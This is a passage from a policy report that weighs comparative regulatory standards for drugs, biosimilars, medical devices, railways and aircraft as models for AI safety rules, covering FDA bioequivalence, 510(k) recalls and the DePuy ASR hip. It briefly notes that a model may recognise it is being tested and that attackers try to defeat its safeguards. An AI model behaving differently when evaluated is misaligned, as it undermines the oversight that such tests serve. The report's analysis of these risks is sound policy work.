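| B | 24 | 20% | 85% | 77% to 94% | Fails |
| C | 24 | 40% | 95% | 78% to 115% | Fails |
| C, larger study | 36 | 40% | 95% | 81% to 111% | Passes |

Generic B fails even though its measured ratio is above 80%, because the study can't rule out a true ratio below 80%. Generic C has the same measured ratio as A, but its blood levels vary so much that the company needs more volunteers to show that it is close enough.

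### Why the rule doesn't allow a 20% difference in dose

A generic must contain the same amount of active ingredient as the original, although many people believe it may contain 20% less. The 80% to 125% limits apply to the confidence interval for how much of the drug reaches the blood, relative to the original. Davit and colleagues cite an estimate that generics whose average exposure differs from the original's by more than 12% or 13% are unlikely to pass. A generic whose true exposure is 20% below the original's has less than a 5% chance of passing a study.

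That figure is for one study, and a company could run several. If it ran ten studies of a generic right at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass might be about 40%. Until July 2009, companies didn't have to submit failed studies. They now have to submit every bioequivalence study of the formulation they want to sell. AI developers would need a similar rule under a comparative standard, because rerunning a benchmark costs far less than running a drug study.

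The FDA once accepted generics if their averages showed no statistically significant difference from the original's. This rule favored noisy data and rejected some nearly identical products because companies had measured them precisely. The agency then required studies large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, which made some highly variable drugs impossible to approve. It later adopted the two one-sided tests.

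### Evidence that generics match the originals

Davit and colleagues reviewed 2,070 studies of generics that the FDA approved from 1996 to 2007. On average, the generic differed from the original by 4.35% in peak concentration and 3.56% in total exposure. Total exposure differed by less than 10% in nearly 98% of the studies. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations using immunosuppressants* found similar average differences, 5.1% and 4.5%, in 120 studies of nine drugs.

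Both reviews covered only generics that had passed, so they can't show how many products failed. The pass rule also makes large differences rare, although it doesn't guarantee an average as low as 4%. Most of the volunteers in Davit and colleagues' review were healthy and under 60, so the results are weaker evidence about older patients who take several medicines.

Trials that measure patients' health are a more direct check. *Generic versus brand-name drugs used in cardiovascular diseases* (Manzoli, Flacco and colleagues, 2015) combined 74 randomised trials. For measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol, the standardised difference between generics and originals was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.08. The whole interval is well below 0.2, the level under which Manzoli and colleagues count a difference as very small, so this is good evidence of equivalence and not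 just a failure to find a difference.

The trials provide much less evidence about serious harm. Only three, with 667 people, reported deaths or major heart problems. People taking generics had five serious side effects possibly related to the drugs, and people taking brand-name drugs had three. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.40 to 7.20, which is too wide to rule out a sevenfold increase in the odds. Larger observational studies add to this evidence. Davit and colleagues cite one that followed 49,673 people taking brand-name or generic metoprolol, a heart drug, and found no difference in the rate of serious cardiovascular events.

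The strongest doubts concern drugs for which a small change in concentration can matter. In an Israeli study of 975 patients who switched to a generic version of the blood thinner warfarin, some needed higher doses to get the same effect. Two smaller studies of other generic versions found no such problem. The American Academy of Neurology opposed switching patients to generic epilepsy drugs without their doctor's approval. In 2009 the FDA held that doctors could substitute generics even for these drugs, but it had tightened the limits on strength for both brand-name and generic versions of one sensitive drug, the thyroid medicine levothyroxine.

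### Two comparisons that failed

Budeprion XL 300 mg was a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL. The FDA approved it in December 2006 using studies of the 150 mg tablet, assuming the 300 mg tablet would behave the same way. According to FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013), patients who switched to it soon began reporting that it worked less well.

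In 2007, the FDA reviewed the complaints and still considered the two drugs equivalent, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society article *Teva Withdraws Antidepressant After Bioequivalence Concerns Validated by FDA*. The FDA asked the manufacturers to test the 300 mg tablet in patients who had complained, but they gave up in 2011 because they couldn't recruit enough. The FDA had meanwhile decided to sponsor its own study of 24 healthy volunteers, and the results in August 2012 showed that the tablet had failed.

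The FDA changed the product's rating to show that the data did not support equivalence, and the manufacturers stopped shipping it. The agency also asked the makers of the four other 300 mg generics for new studies. Three passed, but the fourth, made by Watson, failed, and the company agreed to withdraw it in 2013. The FDA stopped accepting the 150 mg results as evidence about the 300 mg tablet.

The second case involved two generic versions of Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that releases its ingredient over 10 to 12 hours. FDA approved Mallinckrodt's version in 2012 and the version from Kremers Urban (then called Kudco) in 2013. FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Methylphenidate Hydrochloride Extended Release Tablets (generic Concerta)* reports nearly 200 complaints of insufficient effect for Mallinckrodt's product and over 100 for Kudco's by June 2014.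 The complaints were few compared with the number of users, but substantially more than for the original.

The FDA found that in some people, the generics may release the drug more slowly between the seventh and twelfth hours. A child who took a tablet at 8 a.m. might have too little medicine from 3 p.m. to 8 p.m. Two products can have the same peak and total exposure and still differ in this way. Both generics had met the FDA's standard at the time, so the standard was inadequate.

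In November 2014, the FDA changed the products' ratings so that pharmacists would no longer substitute them automatically, revised its test, and gave the companies six months to pass it or withdraw. Neither company did either, and in October 2016 the FDA proposed to revoke both approvals (FDA, *Methylphenidate Hydrochloride Extended Release Tablets (generic Concerta) made by Mallinckrodt and Kudco*, 2016). An FDA-commissioned study that began in October 2014 also found that Mallinckrodt's product did not meet the criteria for bioequivalence. The process can be very slow when a company resists. *This Week at FDA* (Craven, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Kremers Urban had obtained a hearing on the proposal, almost ten years after the FDA made it.

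### Biosimilars

Biologics are medicines, such as antibodies, made in living cells. Their molecules are large and vary slightly even between batches from one manufacturer, so a competitor can't make an exact copy. It can instead make a **biosimilar**, which the FDA may approve under a 2009 law. The legal test requires the applicant to show that there are no "clinically meaningful differences" from the reference product (quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process*, 2025).

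A biosimilar's molecule differs from the original drug's, so its manufacturer needs more evidence than a generic manufacturer does. It compares the two drugs' structure and function in the laboratory, their concentrations in the blood, and how often each provokes an immune reaction. The FDA also used to expect a trial comparing how well the two drugs work in patients. Such trials take one to three years and cost about $24 million each, according to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026).

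In October 2025, the FDA proposed to stop routinely asking for these trials. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars* (2025) explains that the other three kinds of evidence would generally be enough for therapeutic proteins. One condition is that a study of the drug's concentration in the blood is feasible and clinically relevant. As RAPS notes, a company may still need an efficacy trial for a product that acts locally, because its concentration in the blood may not show how much reaches the place where it acts.

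There is a good statistical argument for the FDA's plan to cut comparative efficacy studies. Suppose that a biologic helps 60% of patients. To show that a biosimilar's success rate is no more than 3 percentage points lower, a company would need about 5,600 patients in each group. A smaller trial might miss a defect that laboratory instruments could detect in a few samples. Biosimilar companies supported the plan, while PhRMA, which represents the makers of original drugs, objected (Eglovitch, 2026, *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies*). Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome.

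The proposal was still a non-binding draft in March 2026, when the FDA went further. *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew its 2015 guidance and proposed letting companies compare blood concentrations with those from a version of the reference drug approved outside the United States, if they can justify this scientifically. This would save money, but companies would also have to show that the foreign version is a good guide to the American one.

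The FDA had approved one biosimilar when it issued the 2015 guidance and 86 by January 2026. It therefore compared laboratory results with patient trials for about a decade before proposing to rely mainly on laboratory results.

### Which of these conditions AI models meet

Approval by comparison works for generic drugs partly because all generic versions of a drug normally have to match the same original, which doctors have usually prescribed for years. If each generic only had to match the previous one, and each delivered 10% less exposure than the one before, the fifth would give patients 59% of the original exposure. AI developers often compare a new model with their last one or with the best one available, either of which may be only months old. They could keep an old model's parameters and test against it for years, but they would have to allow for new jailbreaks that make the old model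 riskier than it was when they accepted it.

A generic manufacturer can also buy the original drug and measure its levels in the blood without the original manufacturer's help. An AI developer can pay to use a competitor's model, but it usually can't test that model with the safeguards removed.

Having **the same active substance** is the condition that AI models are furthest from meeting. A new model usually comes from a new training run, so it resembles a new drug for an old disease. A company can't get such a drug approved by showing that it reaches the same concentration in the blood as an existing one. The closest equivalent to a generic is the same model running on different hardware, or a compressed copy, but Singh's comparisons showed that even a compressed copy can behave differently.

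Regulators can approve a biosimilar that differs slightly from the original drug, but only if scientists can identify the differences and judge whether they matter. Nobody can yet examine the parameters of two large models and list all the ways their behaviour will differ.

Approval by comparison works for drugs partly because regulators can measure a quantity that predicts the outcome. For most drugs, the concentration in the blood is a good guide to the effect. Test scores are a much less reliable guide to the harm a model can do. For example, novices gained far more from language models in Zhang's computer-based tests than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Unlike a tablet, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, and it faces attackers who try to defeat its safeguards.

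AI researchers could do what the FDA did with biosimilars and run trials with people alongside the cheaper tests until they know how well the tests predict the trial results. Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to estimate uplift from benchmark scores would require this.

**Agreed limits.** The FDA set the 80% to 125% rule for every company before any of them ran their studies, so a company can't choose a margin to suit its own product. A regulator could easily impose a common limit on AI developers, who now mostly choose their own, but the number would be hard to justify. The FDA's experts could judge that a 20% difference is harmless for most drugs because doctors have experience of how patients respond to different doses. Nobody has comparable experience of how a 20% higher score on a virology test changes the chance of an attack.

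A drug can be approved as a match for its reference and still have manufacturing defects. Craven reports that in 2026, Fresenius Kabi recalled Tyenne, a biosimilar of an arthritis drug, after finding glass particles in its vials. AI models have an advantage in manufacturing control because every copy of a model's parameters is identical.

Developers can change a model's filters, instructions and tools after release, but drug manufacturers can't freely change how they make an approved product. In October 2026, the FDA finalised guidance on what information biosimilar manufacturers should submit when they change their manufacturing process (Legal 500, *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes*, 2026). A similar rule for AI would require developers to report changes to safeguards and tools, and to repeat any comparison that the changes affect.

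The FDA took almost six years to get Budeprion XL 300 mg off the market. A developer can switch off a closed model within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Problems with either kind of model are hard to detect. The FDA investigated Budeprion and the Concerta generics because patients complained that their medicine wasn't working, but an attacker who gets useful help from a model has no reason to report it.

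The consequences of a mistaken approval also differ between generic drugs and AI models. The FDA identified no serious safety concerns with the two Concerta generics, and patients who benefited too little could ask their doctors for another version. Withdrawing a model after someone has used it to make a pathogen would not undo the harm.

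## How well has approval by comparison worked for medical devices?

In the United States, section 510(k) of the device law lets a company take a medical device through government review by comparing it with one already on the market. The route dates from 1976, so it has a much longer record than any comparative standard for AI models. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a defence of the route by a lawyer who specialises in FDA matters, reports that about 98% of the devices that need review before sale take it. In fiscal 2013, the FDA cleared 2,895 devices this way and approved 44 through the stricter alternative.

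### How a temporary measure became the main route

The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes:

- **Class I** devices, such as a tube that delivers oxygen through the nose, must meet general rules on matters like manufacturing quality. Most need no review before sale.
- **Class II** devices, such as a dialysis machine, must also meet rules specific to their type.
- **Class III** devices, such as a replacement heart valve, need **premarket approval**. The maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective, typically with a clinical trial. This is an absolute standard.

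Congress put every new type of device in Class III unless the FDA moved it. Devices already on sale in 1976 could stay on the market while the FDA decided how to classify them, so their makers would have had an unfair advantage over companies with similar new products. Congress therefore let a new device follow the same rules as an older one if the two were "substantially equivalent". The company only had to notify the FDA 90 days before selling it.

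Congress expected this provision to matter little once the FDA had finished classifying the older devices, but the classification took 14 years. The FDA also issued very few of the performance standards Congress had planned for Class II, and notification became the main way for devices to reach the market. The FDA didn't publish a working definition of substantial equivalence until 1986.

Congress wrote that definition into law in 1990. It also stopped requiring companies that cited a newer device to trace a chain of clearances back to a device from before 1976. Shapiro considers this an improvement because it let the comparisons keep up with technology. The change also meant companies no longer had to refer to any fixed starting point.

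### The decision steps

The device a company chooses for comparison is its **predicate device**. The FDA then works through these questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technology? If so, the FDA clears the new device.
4. If the technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? If so, the FDA refuses clearance.
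5. Are there sound methods for testing the effects of the difference, and do the results show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate?

Shapiro illustrates the fourth step with an example from FDA guidance. An older device keeps a patient's airway open from inside the throat, and a new one does so by applying a vacuum to the outside of the neck. They have the same purpose, but the vacuum could affect nerves in the neck. Nobody had to consider that risk for the older device, so the comparison can't cover it.

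The FDA has some freedom in deciding what counts as the same use. Cytori Therapeutics wanted to compare a device that extracts stem cells from fat with devices that extract cells from blood and bone marrow. The FDA decided that these were different uses, and in 2013 a federal appeals court deferred to the agency's judgement.

A new device must be as safe and effective as its predicate, but the law sets no numerical margin like the limits for generic drugs. Shapiro reports that the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions. Companies otherwise rely on evidence such as laboratory tests of strength, sterility and electrical safety. A new device can match its predicate on all of these and still do worse in patients.

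If a device has no suitable predicate, it stays in Class III and needs premarket approval. But if its risk is low or moderate, the company can ask for a "de novo" classification, in which the FDA weighs the device's own benefits and risks. A device classified this way can serve as a predicate for later ones. The FDA had created 47 device types through this process by May 2014.

The de novo route gives a chain of comparisons a properly assessed starting point. Many older chains lack one because they start from devices on sale in 1976, which expert panels classified by type, generally without examining individual products in detail. The EU Code's market-date route has a similar weakness, because it lets developers use pre-July 2025 models as references without a full assessment.

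### A hip replacement with 95 ancestors

DePuy's ASR was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved against a metal socket. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates, their predicates, and so on, and found 95 different devices. The ancestry was this large partly because a company can claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices. This also means a new product can combine features that nobody has tested together.

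Ardaugh and colleagues point out that nobody has assessed the safety and effectiveness of many of the devices that companies cite as predicates, and that some are no longer in use because they did badly in patients. An article by RAPS quotes their conclusion that the ASR "was never shown to be safe and effective". Its chain of 95 devices did not include the evidence that one good trial would have provided.

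Patients with the ASR needed repeat surgery unusually often. According to the passage RAPS quotes, an Australian registry comparing the ASR with all other conventional hip replacements showed this after nine months, and the gap then widened sharply. The ASR was later recalled, according to Citeline's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that in May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients.

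Ardaugh and colleagues say that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before the hip went on sale, but a small trial could have missed it. If 2% of ordinary hips and 4% of a new design needed replacing within a year, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A national registry can collect that many cases, but only after surgeons have started implanting the device. Ardaugh and colleagues therefore also supported a registry sanctioned by the FDA. Redberg wants randomised trials for all high-risk devices, and told UCSF (2013) that even premarket approval doesn't always require them.

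Section 510(k) was never meant for devices as risky as metal-on-metal hips, but these belonged to a group of older Class III types that could use it until the FDA decided whether to require premarket approval. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, cites a government audit which found that the FDA cleared 228 of 342 510(k) submissions for this group from 2003 to 2007.

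Shapiro calls this a transitional problem that has no bearing on the route's value for moderate-risk devices. That is a fair description of the law's design, but the transition had lasted 38 years when he wrote, and about two dozen types of high-risk device were still using the route. An AI standard that allowed comparisons only until regulators had something better could also end up allowing them for decades.

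### What recall counts can show

Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined the 113 most serious US device recalls from 2005 to 2009. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k) and given premarket approval to 21 (19%). The other 12 were exempt from review or counterfeit. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that premarket approval was clearly better at protecting patients.

Shapiro objects that the study ignored how many more devices go through 510(k) than through other routes. If 98% of reviewed devices take that route but account for only 71% of the serious recalls, they have a lower rate of serious recalls than other reviewed devices. He would also exclude the 13 cleared devices of high-risk types, because 510(k) wasn't designed for them.

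*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* followed devices that entered the market from 2008 to 2017, which is a better method because it gives the chance that a device will be recalled. The table combines its results with the number of devices the FDA cleared or approved in fiscal 2013:

| | Cleared through 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in fiscal 2013 | 2,895 | 44 |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
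| Chance of a most serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Most serious recalls to expect from that year's devices | About 26 | About 3 |

Zuckerman and colleagues were therefore right that most serious recalls involve cleared devices, and Shapiro was right that any one cleared device is much less likely to have one. Likewise, an AI standard that reliably picks out low-risk models can still let through most of the total harm if it lets through most of the models.

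Neither result shows which kind of review is better. Devices that need premarket approval are riskier, and Shapiro accepts that a proper study would have to account for this. Recall rates also vary with the kind of device. For example, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2% of 3,194 cleared plastic surgery devices had been recalled, 0.3% in the most serious category. A fair test would compare similar devices that had gone through different kinds of review.

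Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Some result from manufacturing or labelling mistakes, which comparing designs couldn't have prevented. And a device may never be recalled if its failures look like the normal course of a disease, because somebody has to notice the problem first.

### Do problems pass from one device to the next?

Two studies published together in 2023 looked for a link between a device's recalls and its predicates.

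In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 156 cleared devices that had a recall of the most serious class from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had used a predicate that had itself had such a recall. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Devices whose predicates had a recall of the most serious class were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall as matched devices whose predicates had not (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

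Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. About 11.4% of the devices had a recall in one of the two more serious categories. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled themselves. Devices that cited more predicates were also slightly more likely to be recalled, which fits the worry about untested combinations.

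Both studies are good evidence that a predicate's recalls are a warning sign, but not that companies copied the predicate's flaws. Some kinds of device may be hard to make safely. If infusion pumps often fail, for instance, a recalled pump will tend to have a recalled pump as its predicate, even if the two failed for different reasons.

Banning the worst predicates would probably prevent few recalls. Only 0.8% of the devices in Everhart and colleagues' study, or about 280, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if the predicates' recalls caused the whole 9.3-point increase, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Kadakia and colleagues' larger ratio suggests that a ban might do more to prevent the most serious recalls.

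Everhart and colleagues also found that devices had slightly fewer recalls if their newest predicate was older. This may be because an old predicate's faults have had time to show up, or because companies cite old predicates for simple products that rarely change, such as condoms. If the first explanation is right, AI developers have reason to be careful about using a model released a few months earlier as a reference.

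US law allows a recalled device to serve as a predicate unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found that it broke certain rules. A voluntary recall alone doesn't disqualify it, as Infection Control Today explains. Devices that relied on a predicate stay on sale after its removal because the FDA treats each device individually once it has cleared it, as Harvey (2023) points out in *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?* The EU Code is stricter, giving developers six months to find another reference or complete the assessment they skipped.

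### Does equivalence amount to safety?

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that the FDA had asked to review the 510(k) process, recommended replacing it. Shapiro recounts that the Institute concluded the process could not be made to evaluate safety and effectiveness as long as its test was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The Institute relied partly on *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker lead, in which the Supreme Court treated clearance as a finding that a device was equivalent to older ones, not that it was safe.

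Shapiro replies that the Court was describing the law as it stood in 1982, when the FDA cleared the lead. Since 1990, the law has required a new device with different technology to be as safe and effective as its predicate. He also says submissions once consisted of a short description and can now include thousands of pages of test data. The FDA agrees, and says it relies partly on its earlier finding that there is reasonable assurance of the predicate's safety.

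The disagreement is about that earlier finding. If the FDA properly assessed the first device in a chain, or if decades of use have shown that it is safe, the later comparisons have a sound basis. Shapiro argues that most types of device on sale in 1976 now have such a record. This argument is convincing for an oxygen tube but much less so for the ASR, a new design that nobody had shown to be safe.

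Shapiro also cites the Institute's statement that it did not believe unsafe devices were causing a public health crisis, and argues that the FDA and doctors would know if they were. The Institute weakened its case by not identifying any unsafe devices. But the evidence against the ASR came from an Australian registry, so American doctors and regulators may not quickly notice every bad device.

His best argument is about efficiency. If a company adds a new coating to a knee implant, the FDA can concentrate on whether the coating is toxic or affects how well the implant stays in place, without deciding again whether artificial knees work. A company seeking premarket approval, by contrast, has to prove everything itself, and the FDA generally can't use another company's data without permission. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023)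 quotes Karaca-Mandic, one of Everhart's co-authors, saying that the 510(k) route "energizes innovation and competition" but needs more guidance on certain features of submissions.

This argument depends on being able to assess the parts of a device separately. Shapiro says this is usually possible for moderate-risk devices, where engineers can test toxicity, electrical safety, strength and sterility one at a time. Large AI models do not fit this description well, because further training to improve one ability can change seemingly unrelated behaviour.

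### Reforms to the choice of predicate

Companies tend to choose recent predicates. In Shapiro's sample of 200 clearances, the median predicate was about four and a half years old, so a typical chain from 1976 to 2014 would have had eight or nine links.

In 2018 the FDA decided that companies should rely on newer predicates. To encourage manufacturers to offer the latest improvements, it considered publishing a list of devices that had relied on predicates more than ten years old. After public comments, it concluded that it should not focus on age. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that an older implant may have long-term evidence of safety, while newer software may have better protection against cyberattacks. Everhart and colleagues' finding that older predicates were associated with fewer recalls supports that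 conclusion.

An AI developer choosing a reference model would have to weigh an older model's longer record against the possibility that it is easier to jailbreak.

The 2023 document recommends choosing a predicate that:

1. the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
2. has continued to perform safely in use, judging by reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions;
3. has no unresolved safety problems related to its design or use;
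4. has not had a recall related to its design.

If no such predicate exists, the company should explain how its device deals with the known problems. The FDA also wants companies to describe their choice of predicate in the public summary of each clearance. Companies now write these summaries themselves, and Shapiro, who complains that they tend to be deliberately vague, wants the FDA to publish its reviewers' reasoning. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of 77 meshes through 771 connections, but could not follow some chains further back because the records didn't name the predicates.

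These are sensible recommendations, but a company can ignore them. The guidance does not change the legal test, and Shapiro says the law gives the FDA no authority to disregard an earlier clearance. The FDA still marked the guidance as a draft on its website in March 2026 and listed it as "under construction" in its plan for fiscal 2026.

The FDA can take stronger action against a whole type of device. In 2014, it proposed moving surgical mesh used in vaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse into Class III, which would require every company selling it to apply for premarket approval. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule barring all developers from using comparison for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, once models became dangerous enough.

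### Medical devices that use AI

The FDA keeps a public list, which it cautions is not exhaustive, of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology's share at 76%. Most of these devices reached the market through 510(k).

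*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared by comparison in 2024. About 81% relied on a single predicate. Together, the devices had 141 different main predicates, 91 of which also used AI. The FDA had authorized only 4 of the 141 through the de novo route and had cleared the other 137 by comparison.

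The remaining 50 main predicates were not identified as using AI. Many companies therefore showed that an AI product was equivalent to conventional software or equipment. This can be reasonable if the two products do the same job, but similar average performance can hide important differences. Suppose an older program finds 90% of fractures in both adults and children. In a test on 900 adults and 100 children with fractures, a new AI tool finds 92% of the adults' fractures and 72% of the children's. It also finds 90% overall, but it misses almost three times as many of the children's fractures as the older program.

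Harvey, a radiologist, argues that substantial equivalence makes little sense for AI because no two models trained on different data are the same. But the law doesn't require the same technology, and a company can use test results to show that a different technology performs as well as the existing one. His better argument is that a model's performance can vary between hospitals and change over time, so a test that shows equivalence at three hospitals may be weak evidence about a fourth.

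He also objects that the FDA uses one product code for software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and software that flags possible brain aneurysms on head scans, even though the risks of missing each condition differ. The shared code doesn't prove that the FDA would accept one as evidence for the other. The *Cytori* decision suggests that the FDA could refuse, since it may define the intended use narrowly.

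It is less certain whether reviewers use that freedom consistently. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, summarises earlier criticism that the FDA has no clear definitions of "intended use" and "indications for use". Unclear definitions can lead to "predicate creep", a gradual change in which each device resembles the last but the newest is very different from the first. AI software may be especially prone to this because a developer can extend it to a new task without building new hardware.

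Recalls of AI devices have been uncommon. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that most happened soon after clearance and most involved products that lacked clinical validation. This suggests that testing in patients would have caught some problems, but the low number of recalls is weak evidence that the other devices work well. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that a gradual decline in performance doesn't count as an event that must be reported to the FDA, so the agency's database can't capture it.

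The FDA has adapted its rules to let companies update AI devices without a new submission each time. Under a "predetermined change control plan", a company says in advance which changes it may make and what criteria each must meet. This should discourage companies from loosening the criteria after seeing results.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, will further test the comparative approach. According to The Medical Futurist, the FDA had not authorised any device that used it by September 2026. In a discussion paper that August, the FDA suggested a "competency assessment" inspired by how doctors train and qualify. A company would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical use. The assessment would test whether the device does its job, without relying on a predicate. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled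 Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no policy. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI.

If the FDA assessed the first such device directly, through the de novo route, that device could serve as a predicate, and later products could again reach the market by comparison. The FDA would then have to decide whether two systems that can each answer almost any medical question have the same intended use.

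## How do railways, aviation and self-driving cars use comparative standards?

Railway regulators accept comparisons much as device regulators do, but are stricter about what can serve as the reference. Aviation regulators let a manufacturer carry over an old approval to a changed aircraft. For self-driving cars, the usual baseline is a human driver.

### Railways

French rail engineers developed a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). Tchiehe and Gauthier's *Classification of Risk Acceptability and Risk Tolerability Factors* explains that under this principle, a new system should be at least as safe as the one that existed before. In 2003, a French decree made a similar principle, GAME ("overall at least equivalent"), a legal duty for urban metros and trams.

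The word "overall" could let an operator trade one danger for another. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for guided transport, limits such trades. An operator can make up for a weak component with a stronger one or with an operating rule. But it can't make up for a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires by hitting fewer pedestrians, because accidents that kill many people at once need separate treatment.

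Operators also can't take credit for lives saved when people switch from cars to the new line. A tram line twice as dangerous as existing ones might still reduce deaths overall if it took enough drivers off the road. STRMTG excludes this argument because accepting it would inevitably make future lines less safe. An AI developer makes a similar argument when it says that its model draws users away from a more dangerous one.

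A metro or tram system can serve as a reference only if it has run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. It must also be comparable in function and operating conditions, so a metro is compared with a metro and a tram with a tram. The operator must identify every difference between the new system and the reference and show that it has dealt with each one. It must also check the reference against current technical standards and close or justify any gaps, so that a new line doesn't simply copy the weaknesses of an old one.

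A two-year record may not include rare accidents. A line that has a serious derailment once every 20 years on average has about a 90% chance of getting through two years without one. Counting near-accidents helps because they are more common. The check against current standards also means the operator doesn't depend on the reference's record alone.

The European Union has a common method for the whole rail sector, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). An organisation that wants to make a significant change to a railway must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can choose among three ways of doing this:

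1. **Codes of practice:** it follows written rules that the rail sector widely recognises.
2. **A reference system:** it compares the new system with a similar existing one.
3. **Explicit risk estimation:** it estimates the risk and judges it against criteria based on EU or national law.

It can use different methods for different hazards. An independent body assesses the work but can't dictate the method. The French metro guide is less flexible and allows comparison only where no relevant technical standards exist.

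Under the EU method, a reference system must have similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environmental conditions to the new system. Its use must also have shown that its safety is acceptable, and it must still qualify for approval today in the country concerned. The EU Code for AI models has no equivalent of this last condition for models that were on the market before July 2025.

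If the new system differs from the reference, the organisation must show that the new system is at least as safe. If it can't, it must use one of the other two methods to add safety measures for the differences. Suppose an operator wants to install a signalling system that already runs on a similar line, but with a new radio link. The operator can rely on the comparison for the parts that are the same, but must assess the radio link separately.

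The organisation making a change uses expert judgement to decide whether it is significant. It must consider how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor or reverse the change. It must also consider "additionality", meaning all the recent safety-related changes that it judged too small to be significant. An operator that makes five minor changes to a braking system must therefore assess all five together. The weakness is that the organisation judges its own changes, although it has to document its judgements.

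Comparing two railway systems is informative because engineers can list the differences between them and the reference system has a record under similar conditions. With two large AI models, engineers usually can't list the differences, and the reference model usually has no such record.

### Changing an approved aircraft

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, a regulator's approval of a design. If it later changes the design, it can usually apply to amend the certificate instead of starting again. The regulator accepts the old design and concentrates on what has changed. Unlike in a non-inferiority test, the maker doesn't have to compare the new aircraft's total risk with the old one's.

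In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits this through the "changed product rule". FAA (2000) introduced the current version because fewer designs were completely new and more were old designs with multiple changes. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that small changes had added up to significant differences from the original product.

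Under the rule, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, a change and the areas it affects must meet the safety regulations in force when the maker applies. The maker can use older regulations in three cases:

- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
- the change doesn't affect the part in question;
- meeting the newest regulation would be impractical or would add little to safety.

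If an aircraft maker fits new engines to a design from the 1960s, the engines may have to meet today's regulations while the doors only have to meet the original ones. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones. If a design feature is so unusual that current regulations don't cover it, the FAA sets special conditions. A sufficiently extensive change requires a new type certificate.

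### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX, the fourth generation, received an amended certificate in March 2017, based on the certificate of its predecessor, the 737 NG. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, the MAX had to meet some regulations from 1967, some from 2012, when Boeing applied, and some from the years between.

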